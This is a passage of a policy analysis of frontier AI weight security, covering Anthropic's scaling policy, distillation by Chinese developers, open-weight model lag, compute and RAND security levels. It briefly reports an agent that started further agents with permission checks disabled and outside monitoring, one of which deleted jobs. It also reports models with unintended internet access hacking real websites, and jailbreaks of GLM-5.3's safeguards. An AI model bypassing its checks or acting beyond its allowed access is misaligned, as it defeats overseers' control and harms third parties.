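Some later changes made the policy stricter. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, to demand outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Version 3.3 lowered the harm required to cross the threshold for new weapons from far beyond that of COVID-19 to a comparable level. Version 3.4 loosened the threshold for automated research. Anthropic would not count it as crossed if the overall pace of progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

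### Whether anything still binds

Mowshowitz argues that these changes defeated the purpose of the policy. Outsiders valued the old levels because they required Anthropic to keep its promise even when doing so hurt the company, or admit that it had not. Now Anthropic has to make a strong argument that a model is safe, but it decides itself whether the argument is strong. Mowshowitz writes that a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough. He finds nothing in the policy that would automatically stop a release, and "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He also worries that Anthropic will no longer keep itself ready to pause.

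Anthropic must still publish a risk report every three to six months, show the full text to at least 200 employees and hire a third party about once a year to check that it followed its main procedures. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers create anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Mowshowitz welcomes this requirement but thinks every substantial increase in capability should need the same approval. His criticism is right about outcomes, since Anthropic can follow every procedure, report a high risk and still release the model.

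Anthropic answers that a fixed promise could oblige it to pause even when that would leave the public worse off. It also argues that public goals put useful pressure on the company, because staff have to explain openly why they missed one. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal the company set in February 2026, which was to find jailbreaks for its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The company was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027 but reported success in October 2026. It graded its own work, though it had described the test in advance.

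Amodei relies more on what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that other companies almost always became much more interested in a practice after a few recruits mentioned it. Safety frameworks may be a better example. GovAI credits them with providing a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a policy that one company adopted voluntarily has shaped rules for its competitors.

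In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the recruiting tactic but doubts the strategy of competing for the lead. He argues that it encourages others to build superintelligence faster as well as to copy Anthropic's safety practices, which he thinks are far from good enough. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being first, although he thinks the effect is weaker. The recruiting tactic probably works best for practices that are cheap and that recruits can see. An isolated network for model weights is expensive and hard for recruits to see, and it slows the daily work of the researchers whom companies are competing to hire.

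Anthropic has also acted with more restraint than its policy requires, most recently by delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve weight security and the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. It shows that a leading developer can hold a higher standard alone for at least a few weeks. But SL4 and SL5 would take years to reach, and a company with no binding promise can change its mind in that time.

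### Rules for everyone at once

Both sides of this dispute would prefer rules that apply to every leading developer. Amodei's latest proposals show how much more Anthropic would do under such rules. He wants a law requiring developers to pause for 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model, according to РБК's *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report. Acting alone, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using such a model for research on improving its successors, Lotz reports.

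In June 2026 Anthropic proposed laws on the most serious AI risks (Anthropic, 2026). The laws would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to protect their weights against outsiders and insiders, with stronger protection where a theft would do more damage. They would also have to run regular test attacks, tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found, and report any theft of weights within 15 days. Anthropic does not propose a minimum security level, although it recommends SL4 to the industry for the most dangerous models.

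The existing rules don't set a higher standard either. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Reuters reported in December that the companies had since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. How far the accord improves weight security will depend largely on those standards, because a company with weak rules can easily pass an audit that only checks whether it follows them.

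The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. They must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. They must also encrypt unreleased weights, record where copies are stored and check the backgrounds of people who could access them. Each company decides whether to include states among the attackers it expects. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

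California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by outsiders and its own staff. A company that breaks its framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But the company chooses the level of protection, and it has to report a theft of weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Anthropic's proposal would remove that condition, which makes sense because a state that steals a model to catch up may not injure anyone for years.

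A law of this kind makes it harder for a company to ignore its promises, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz raises the possibility that Anthropic described its roadmap as goals rather than commitments to avoid violating SB 53. A required minimum would remove this incentive, because a company could not avoid the requirement by writing a vaguer policy.

Even a strict American minimum standard would not bind Chinese developers or the Chinese government. Anthropic bases its recommended level of security on the strongest attackers outside any credible safety regime, and writes that developers inside such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. American companies would therefore still need security near SL4 until China joined the regime.

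## The case that stolen weights add little to the danger

Security near SL4 is worth its price only if theft would make the world noticeably more dangerous. A sceptic can doubt this while accepting that China could steal any American model it wanted. A theft adds harm only to the extent that the thief can do more with the stolen model than without it. Chinese developers already learn much of what American models can do by sending them questions, and some publish models that match American ones from six months earlier. A thief also needs many computers to make full use of a stolen model, and better models will soon overtake it. If all this is right, even perfect security would delay dangerous abilities by only a few months. Developers might do more good by spending the money on helping hospitals and software companies prepare.

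### Copying a model by questioning it

The most detailed official account of distillation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from September by the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) of taking billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They write that the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

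The companies collected models' answers and the step-by-step reasoning written out before them, and used both to improve their own models at programming, mathematics, legal work and autonomous tasks. Moonshot AI, for example, used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. The distillers used cloud providers, resellers and grey-market intermediaries to get around the American companies' regional restrictions. They shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and spread their requests so that no single provider saw the whole pattern.

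The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development and write that it brings "significantly shorter" development times and lower costs, but they give no figure for the time saved. They also write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released the first versions of R1 and V3 by early 2025, though it may have used the newer American models for later versions. The advisory is good evidence that distillation happens on a large scale, but it doesn't show how much of China's progress comes from it, which the Asia Society disputes.

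SL5 security would not prevent any of this, because distillers copy a model without accessing its weights. The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and quietly give suspected distillers less useful answers. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) thinks companies may be able to stop direct attempts fairly easily. Stopping a distiller from buying other customers' conversations with the model is much harder.

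### How closely open-weight models follow

The latest measurement of the open-weight gap is Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026. It found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model and scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published this result, had measured the gap in general abilities in May. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government testing bodies, have made similar comparisons. The table draws on AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and on CAISI's assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026) and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

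| Measured by | Abilities | Open-weight models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best available on each day from January to May | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
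| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Part of the spread comes from differences in method. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was clearly better, allowing for error in the scores. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score would have raised the estimated gap from four months to six.

These figures probably understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found them four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions are private, probably because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. Leading companies also withhold some of their most capable models, so nobody can include those in a comparison. A fair estimate is that open-weight models are four to ten months behind the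 best released models. It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed from a range of six to ten months in 2025, but Barry's later figure is at the top of AISI's new range.

One recent case strongly supports the sceptic's view. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders. Within five months Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same kind, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, and Barry's longer gap suggests that GLM-5.3 may still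 be somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview. Even so, anyone can now download a model that can attack software on its own, and nobody had to steal weights to make that possible.

Zhipu is very unlikely to have learned this from Mythos Preview, since so few people could use it. It may have learned some of it from GPT-5.5, a public model with similar strengths that the US agencies accuse Zhipu of distilling, or its researchers may have worked it out themselves. Either way, restricting access to the most capable model did not keep its abilities scarce for long.

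### Computing power

Running a model takes far less computing power than training a better one, so a shortage of chips limits a thief who wants to train a better model much more than one who only wants to run the stolen one. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, mostly weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick. About 40 would leave some memory for the computation.

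A state has many more than that. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite pictures of cooling equipment and chip sales figures to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They found that its working chips equal about 81,000 H100s. On the rough arithmetic above, that is enough to run some 2,000 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3, and each copy can work on many tasks at once. A lack of computing power therefore does not stop China from using a stolen model widely.

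Limited computing power is a more serious obstacle to building the stolen model's successor. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. (The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, and its capacity could be anywhere from 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's.) Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the same training would take about six months at Horinger and about 13 days at Colossus 2. Researchers also need computing power for the many experiments that come before a full training run, so a laboratory with little of it can't try many ideas.

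China could use more than one site. Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together these equal roughly 690,000 H100s, or about 60 percent of Colossus 2. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, against 56 in the United States. China's shortage is mainly in advanced chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Chinese developers can train on domestic chips when they have to, but at a higher cost and with less reliable software, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

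How long the shortage lasts depends partly on US export policy. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Without such sales, the shortage looks likely to last. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Huawei's Horinger site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

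### How a stolen model ages

A stolen model gives the thief capabilities that other people lack only until an open-weight model matches it. On current evidence, this takes four to ten months for a model that its developer has already released, and somewhat longer for one stolen straight after training.

How useful those months are depends on what the thief wants to do. A spy agency could use them to break into government networks and copy files, which it would still have after the model became ordinary. A company that stole a model to sell access to it would soon have an outdated product. A model for attacking software also becomes less useful as defenders with newer models find and fix the flaws it relies on. But a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus will be about as helpful in five years, unless vaccines or other defences improve.

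The case that stolen weights add little to the danger is therefore stronger for a thief who wants to compete with the developer than for one who needs the model only once.

### What theft gives that copying does not

Distillation passes on some abilities much better than others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the two government institutes ran in July 2026. When asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs, the best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

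The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers the explanation that Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers learns plenty of programming but very little hacking. The institutes tested the American models with these safeguards switched off, so they measured abilities that a distiller could hardly reach. They did not test this explanation, and other causes are possible, such as what Moonshot AI chose to train for. If it is right, misuse safeguards also protect a model's most dangerous abilities from being copied through distillation, but stealing the weights would bypass that protection because the thief takes the whole model.

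Such differences may not last. GLM-5.3 came out only a month after Kimi K3 and was much better at building exploits. Kimi K3 itself had caught up on another test of long attacks, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Every publicly tested model scored zero on that test at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so within months.

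| | Theft | Distillation | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | The original model | An imitation, weaker where the service refuses to answer | A complete model, usually less capable than the best closed ones |
| Models the developer keeps private | Within reach | Out of reach for outsiders | Out of reach until another developer matches and publishes them |
| Time behind the frontier | None on the day of the theft | The time needed to collect answers and train on them | Roughly four to ten months |
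| Computing power needed | Enough to run the model | Enough to train a model and run it | Enough to run the model |
| Safeguards | The thief can remove them | The copier decides whether to add any | The user can remove most of them |
| Who can prevent it | The developer, through weight security | The developer, through account checks and monitoring | The company that publishes the model, or its government |

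A distiller can copy only a model it can query, so it can learn nothing directly from one that the developer uses only internally. A thief who gets into the developer's systems can take that model too. One good reason to hold a model back is to give defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. If a hostile state had stolen the weights in April, it would have had the same tool as the defenders from the start. AISI likewise describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. A few months may be the only warning for a company with thousands of flaws to fix, though the sceptic counts losing them as a small loss.

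Each month also matters more if the stolen model can do AI research. In the invented example used earlier, the United States is eight months ahead and its automated researcher does five months' worth of ordinary research every month. China steals a copy but has fewer chips, so it gets only two months' worth of research from it each month. The United States then gains three months' worth of research on China every month and regains its eight-month lead in less than three months. Without the theft, China would have continued at the ordinary pace, and the lead would have grown to almost 19 months by then.

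So the sceptic is right that a thief short of chips would soon fall behind. But the United States would still have lost more than ten months of its lead, some of which it could have used to work on safety, and China would be developing AI twice as fast as before the theft. A real thief's speed would depend on how much of AI research consists of experiments that need large numbers of chips, and nobody outside the leading companies knows this well.

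### Small groups

Chip shortages offer almost no protection against criminals or terrorists. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws behind them and built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. A long attempt at the simulated company network costs even less, which AISI puts at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Small models are also improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year.

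A small group is unlikely to steal a leading model itself, but a disgruntled employee or a crime syndicate might steal one and post the weights online. That would have the same effect as an open release on that day, with no warning for defenders.

Criminals already have GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, so a stolen copy of an equally capable American model would add little to the attacks they can carry out. This argument does not apply to dangerous abilities that open-weight models do not yet have. For instance, if a model that could substantially help people make biological weapons leaked, thousands of people could get help that no public model offers.

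### Which thieves and which models

If a state steals a general-purpose model that the developer already sells, the sceptic is mostly right that the theft adds little to the danger. The state's own developers can distill much of what the model does, and open-weight models will match it within a year. The theft still saves the state money and gives it the abilities that classifiers had stopped distillers from copying, but it doesn't change for long who leads the race.

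If a state steals a model that its developer withheld because of its cyber abilities, the theft matters for as long as defenders need to prepare. That has recently been about five months, though the damage done in that time may last longer. The sceptic has no good reply to the case where a state steals an automated researcher, unless the thief's supply of chips limits it much more than in the example above.

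Most of the danger from criminals and terrorists comes from leaked weights, and how much a leak adds depends on what open-weight models can already do. A leaked model no better than the open-weight GLM-5.3 would change little. But a leaked model that could guide a novice through making a weapon might lead to a catastrophe long before any open-weight model could do the same.

All of this depends on other routes to similar capabilities staying open. If American companies learn to stop distillation, Chinese developers will have a stronger reason to steal a model. The same would happen if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, or if their government forbade it. The sceptic's argument applies to the situation in late 2026, but weight security takes years to build, and a developer has to plan for the models and rivals it will have when that work is finished.

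## How far developers' security falls short of stopping states

Public evidence on how well developers protect their weights comes mainly from one newspaper report about OpenAI and Anthropic and from Anthropic's own documents. It suggests that both companies could stop most criminals but could not reliably stop a capable state. Much less is known about their competitors.

### The December 2026 reviews

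On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below RAND's SL3, according to Faisal. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

Other outlets reported the rating slightly differently. Mehta puts both companies below SL3, while ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report, puts them at the third level or slightly below it. The difference matters most for protection against insiders, which SL2 does not cover. A company just short of SL3 might keep out a gang of hackers but have no good defence against an employee who copies the weights.

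EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the rating applies to the companies, while the warning about states applies to their AI systems. A single rating for a company can hide large differences between its models. For example, a popular model running in data centres around the world will be much easier to steal than an unreleased one kept on a few isolated machines.

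Anthropic disputed the account, saying that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because an outsider can't properly check some of the SL3 measures, such as the programme to detect insider threats, and could miss strong defences as easily as weak ones. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

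The objection is only about whether Anthropic is at SL3 or a little below it. Nobody in this dispute, including Anthropic, claims that the company has reached SL4, the first level meant to stop the ordinary operations of leading intelligence agencies.

### What Anthropic writes about its own security

In February 2026 the company published the first Anthropic *Risk Report* (2026) under its new policy. Its security programme for ASL-3 models aims to stop most attackers who do not work for a state, such as criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic lists three groups that the programme does not aim to stop:

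- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new combinations of attacks or by recruiting its staff
- about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can develop new attacks using zero-days
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights

Defending against them, the company writes, "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

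The exclusion of sophisticated insiders is broader than the term suggests. In a footnote, Anthropic defines them as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, with no mention of skill. The programme therefore covers only insiders who have no authorised route to the weights, and leaves out those best placed to steal them. This supports Rosen's view that Anthropic has not fully reached SL3, which covers insiders.

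Anthropic took the same position in its second risk report, published in August. Faisal reports that the company put sophisticated insiders and state attackers with zero-day attacks out of scope. It said that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop them, but that it was investing heavily to do so. A company has little reason to exaggerate its weakness, so this admission is stronger evidence than the leaked rating.

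The August report lists ten security controls, according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). They match the ten that Anthropic described in February. Several of them would get in the way of a hacker who tricks an engineer with a fake login page:

1. The engineer logs in with a physical security key that works only on the genuine site, so a stolen password is of little use.
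2. If the hacker steals the credentials of a session that is already open, Anthropic's systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved networks. Privileged users also have to log in again every hour.
3. If the hacker tries to work from the engineer's own laptop, the laptop blocks any software that Anthropic has not approved.
4. A request for access to the weights needs a second employee's approval.
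5. If the hacker gets that far, limits on outgoing data slow the copying, and automated monitoring may notice it.

A state could get around many of these steps by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability in software that Anthropic has approved, tampering with a server before delivery, or recruiting an employee who already has access. The table compares Anthropic's published controls with some of RAND's requirements.

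| RAND's requirement | Level | What Anthropic has described |
|---|---|---|
| More than one person approves sensitive actions | SL3 | A second employee approves access to the weights |
| A programme detects insider threats | SL3 | Monitoring looks for unusual activity, but insiders with access are out of scope |
| Several independent layers of security | Two at SL3, four at SL4 | Several layers, with no number given |
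| Hardware limits how fast data can leave | SL4 | Limits in the network |
| Chips shield data while they work on it | SL4 | Not among the ten controls |

The ten are only the controls Anthropic considers notable, so it may have others. In August it also blacked out caveats on six of them without showing which six. Such secrecy makes sense for a security programme, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the controls work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not.

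Anthropic has not published its limit on outgoing data. Such details matter because a limit protects a model only if someone notices the copying before it is finished. If the limit were ten megabytes per second, a thief could copy 12 terabytes in two weeks, which might be a whole model. Contractors had unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview for roughly that long in April 2026, though they never reached its weights.

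### The dispute over the ASL-3 standard

Some critics think Anthropic has not met even its own standard. When it introduced its ASL-3 protections in 2025, Anthropic said it had prepared them early to have them ready before a model needed them and to start improving them.

Anthropic's standard promised strong protection against corporate spies. But Claude also runs in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop their own AI models. Critics argue that weights can be no safer than the machines that hold them. A company that owns the building can open a server, attach its own equipment and take as long as it needs. The critics conclude that if the promise covers corporate spies at these companies, Anthropic has probably broken it. Their argument does not depend on any cloud company having tried to steal weights.

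An Anthropic employee replied publicly that the company did seem to be highly protected against the attackers it had promised to stop. The employee thought these attackers included staff at partner companies who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. However, the employee was not responsible for the compliance decision and did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls. The employee added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an attacker it had not promised to stop as a security incident.

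The reply works better for a technician acting alone than for a theft supported by the cloud company's management, because then the people who run the guards, cameras and maintenance records would be helping the thief. Confidential computing, which hides data even from the machine's owner, would remove part of the problem, but RAND does not require it until SL4. Cloud companies have a strong reason not to steal, since they would risk losing a very large customer and the trust of all their others.

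Nobody outside these companies has enough information to settle the dispute. It has also mattered less since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, because some of the strongest protections now depend on other companies adopting them too, as GovAI explains. The weakness the critics identified would still help a state, because a foreign intelligence service that recruited a technician at a cloud company might never have to break into Anthropic.

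### The break-in at OpenAI

The July 2026 break-in at OpenAI is the clearest public example of outsiders getting past a leading developer's first defences. Researchers from the security start-up Hacktron reached OpenAI's private code but did not report reaching any model weights.

Private code is still useful to a thief. It may reveal a model's architecture and describe training methods that took years to develop. It can also show which systems store the weights and how employees connect to them. Programmers also sometimes leave passwords in code by mistake. The reports of the break-in don't indicate how much of this Hacktron found.

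The incident does not prove that OpenAI is below SL3. Meeting that level depends on whether the remaining defences would keep an attacker who is already inside away from the weights, which Hacktron's test did not establish. But Hacktron is a start-up with far fewer people and much less money than an intelligence agency, and it still reached the code. An agency that wanted the weights would have good reason to continue from there, and could spend a year doing so.

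### Other developers

The reviews reported in December covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. An earlier essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most AI companies at SL2 to SL3. If both estimates are right, the two leading companies are now near the top of that range. CSET describes the most advanced American models as "currently vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party", without distinguishing between companies.

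Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can stop these attackers. This is probably true, since the measures needed for SL4 are expensive and would be hard to hide from the rest of the industry. But Anthropic can't know its competitors' defences in detail, and the comparison makes its own weakness look more normal.

The other American companies have published more about their intentions than about their present security:

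- **Google.** Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's scale and recommends about SL4 for a model that can fully automate AI research. It does not give the company's current level.
- **xAI.** Before it became part of SpaceX, the company wrote in 2025 that its security was good enough to stop a motivated thief who did not work for a state. That is close to what Anthropic claims.
- **Meta.** In its 2025 framework, Meta planned to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The second condition would let competition lower the standard.

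One criminal case gives a rare look at Google's defences against insiders. According to a US indictment published in 2024, an engineer copied more than 500 confidential files about Google's AI computing systems to a private account over about a year in 2022 and 2023. The engineer allegedly pasted the contents into a notes program on a company laptop and saved them as new documents, which helped to avoid detection. The files did not contain model weights, which are far larger and much harder to move this way. Google may have fixed the weakness since.

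Little is publicly known about security at Chinese developers. Anyone can download the main models of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, so nobody needs to steal them. Security still matters for the models they have not published, and it would matter more if one of them obtained stolen American weights. A third country or a criminal group could then steal the same model from either company, and the American developer could do nothing to protect the stolen copy.

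### Whether a state has already stolen weights

No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model. The best-known leak happened in 2023, when Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers and somebody posted them online about a week later. That leak was obvious because whoever posted the weights wanted other people to have them.

A state that stole a model would want the theft to go unnoticed. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the developer would find nothing missing. An intelligence service could run its copy in secret, and the developer would see no unusual accounts or requests.

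Recent failures give little reason to count on the developer noticing the theft while it is happening. The security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, describes one such failure on a group of Anthropic's computers with access to very sensitive resources. An employee gave an AI agent on these computers an open-ended task. Because of old instructions, the agent started more agents with their permission checks switched off, and Anthropic's automated monitoring covered none of them. The company found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic thinks the deletion was an accident but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still does not cover all use of such computers.

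In another example from Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet during 141,006 test runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. These failures involved AI agents rather than foreign spies, and the company's security team uses separate tools to look for intruders. But spies would probably be harder to notice, because they try to avoid attention and most of these agents did not.

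A developer that discovered a theft might not announce it. California's reporting rule would probably not cover most thefts by a state, and a government investigating the theft might ask the developer to keep quiet. Several of RAND's experts said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had stayed secret.

The absence of publicly known thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone sees a 30 percent chance that a state has already stolen a leading model and, if so, a 10 percent chance that the theft would be public by now. Hearing of no theft should then lower the estimate from 30 percent to about 28 percent. Even if half of all such thefts became public, the estimate would fall only to about 18 percent.

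The behaviour of Chinese developers is better evidence. They have gone to great trouble to collect billions of tokens of answers from American models, which would make little sense if they already had the weights. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also failed completely at browser attacks that the best American models could often carry out. These companies therefore probably did not have the weights of a current American model at the time. An intelligence agency could still have stolen weights and kept them for its own use to avoid revealing that it had them.

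### The gap by Anthropic's own yardstick

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for developers whose models can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had reached this capability threshold, so its present security can fairly be judged against the recommendation.

Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress with a developer that would normally triple both its computing power and how efficiently it uses that power in a year, a ninefold improvement. Making two years of such progress in one would be an 81-fold improvement. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because research also depends on other things, such as computing power.

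In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its stock market listing, dated 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as quoted by Zinner. In another filing on 10 November, it wrote that it had met it. Only a day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it thought had not reached the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. That assessment is compatible with the 10 November statement, which rests on the models Anthropic expects to build.

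A thief who broke in that week might therefore not have found a full automated researcher. But the company's best models were not all public. Mowshowitz describes an internal model, which Anthropic calls Model 2, that scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic planned to keep Model 2 for its own use, so outsiders could copy it only by stealing the weights.

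Anthropic's security is therefore at least one level below its own recommendation, and moving up that level means being able to stop intelligence agencies, not just crime syndicates. OpenAI would fall short by about the same amount if it reached a similar point in automating research.

Even SL4 might not be enough to protect an automated researcher. A model that could determine which country leads in AI might well become one of the few top priorities of the most capable states, and only SL5 is meant to stop the operations those states reserve for such priorities. Anthropic partly allows for this by tying the required security level to the strongest plausible attackers.

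A state can also try more than once. If each attempt had a 20 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, there would be about a 67 percent chance that at least one of five succeeded. Real attempts are not independent, since a developer that catches one can close that route and look for others. Even so, a developer that expects persistent attacks needs defences that will very probably stop each one, and a good chance of noticing the attempts that fail.

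Anthropic expects the problem to become harder, according to the security blog's summary. The company keeps adding computing power from different providers, some with less mature security than others, and each new site gives attackers another target. Its models are improving faster than its defences. Stealing weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic checks customers more closely and makes distillation harder.

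## What security against states would cost in time and speed

Developers fall short of SL4 and SL5 partly because the work is hard and partly because they have put other work first. A shortfall is due to the race if a company could have bought better security but held back for fear of falling behind, and due to difficulty if no amount of money would buy the protection today. These causes are hard to separate, because a secure data centre that nobody could finish this year might already exist if a company had started on it in 2023.

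Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that the effort was "probably about three years late". She said that US clearances take too long for the AI industry, that many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She added that sealing teams off from one another, as secret government programmes do, would reduce productivity too much. A company without rivals could accept slow clearances and slower research, so even these practical obstacles come partly from the race.

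### What the SL5 Standard requires

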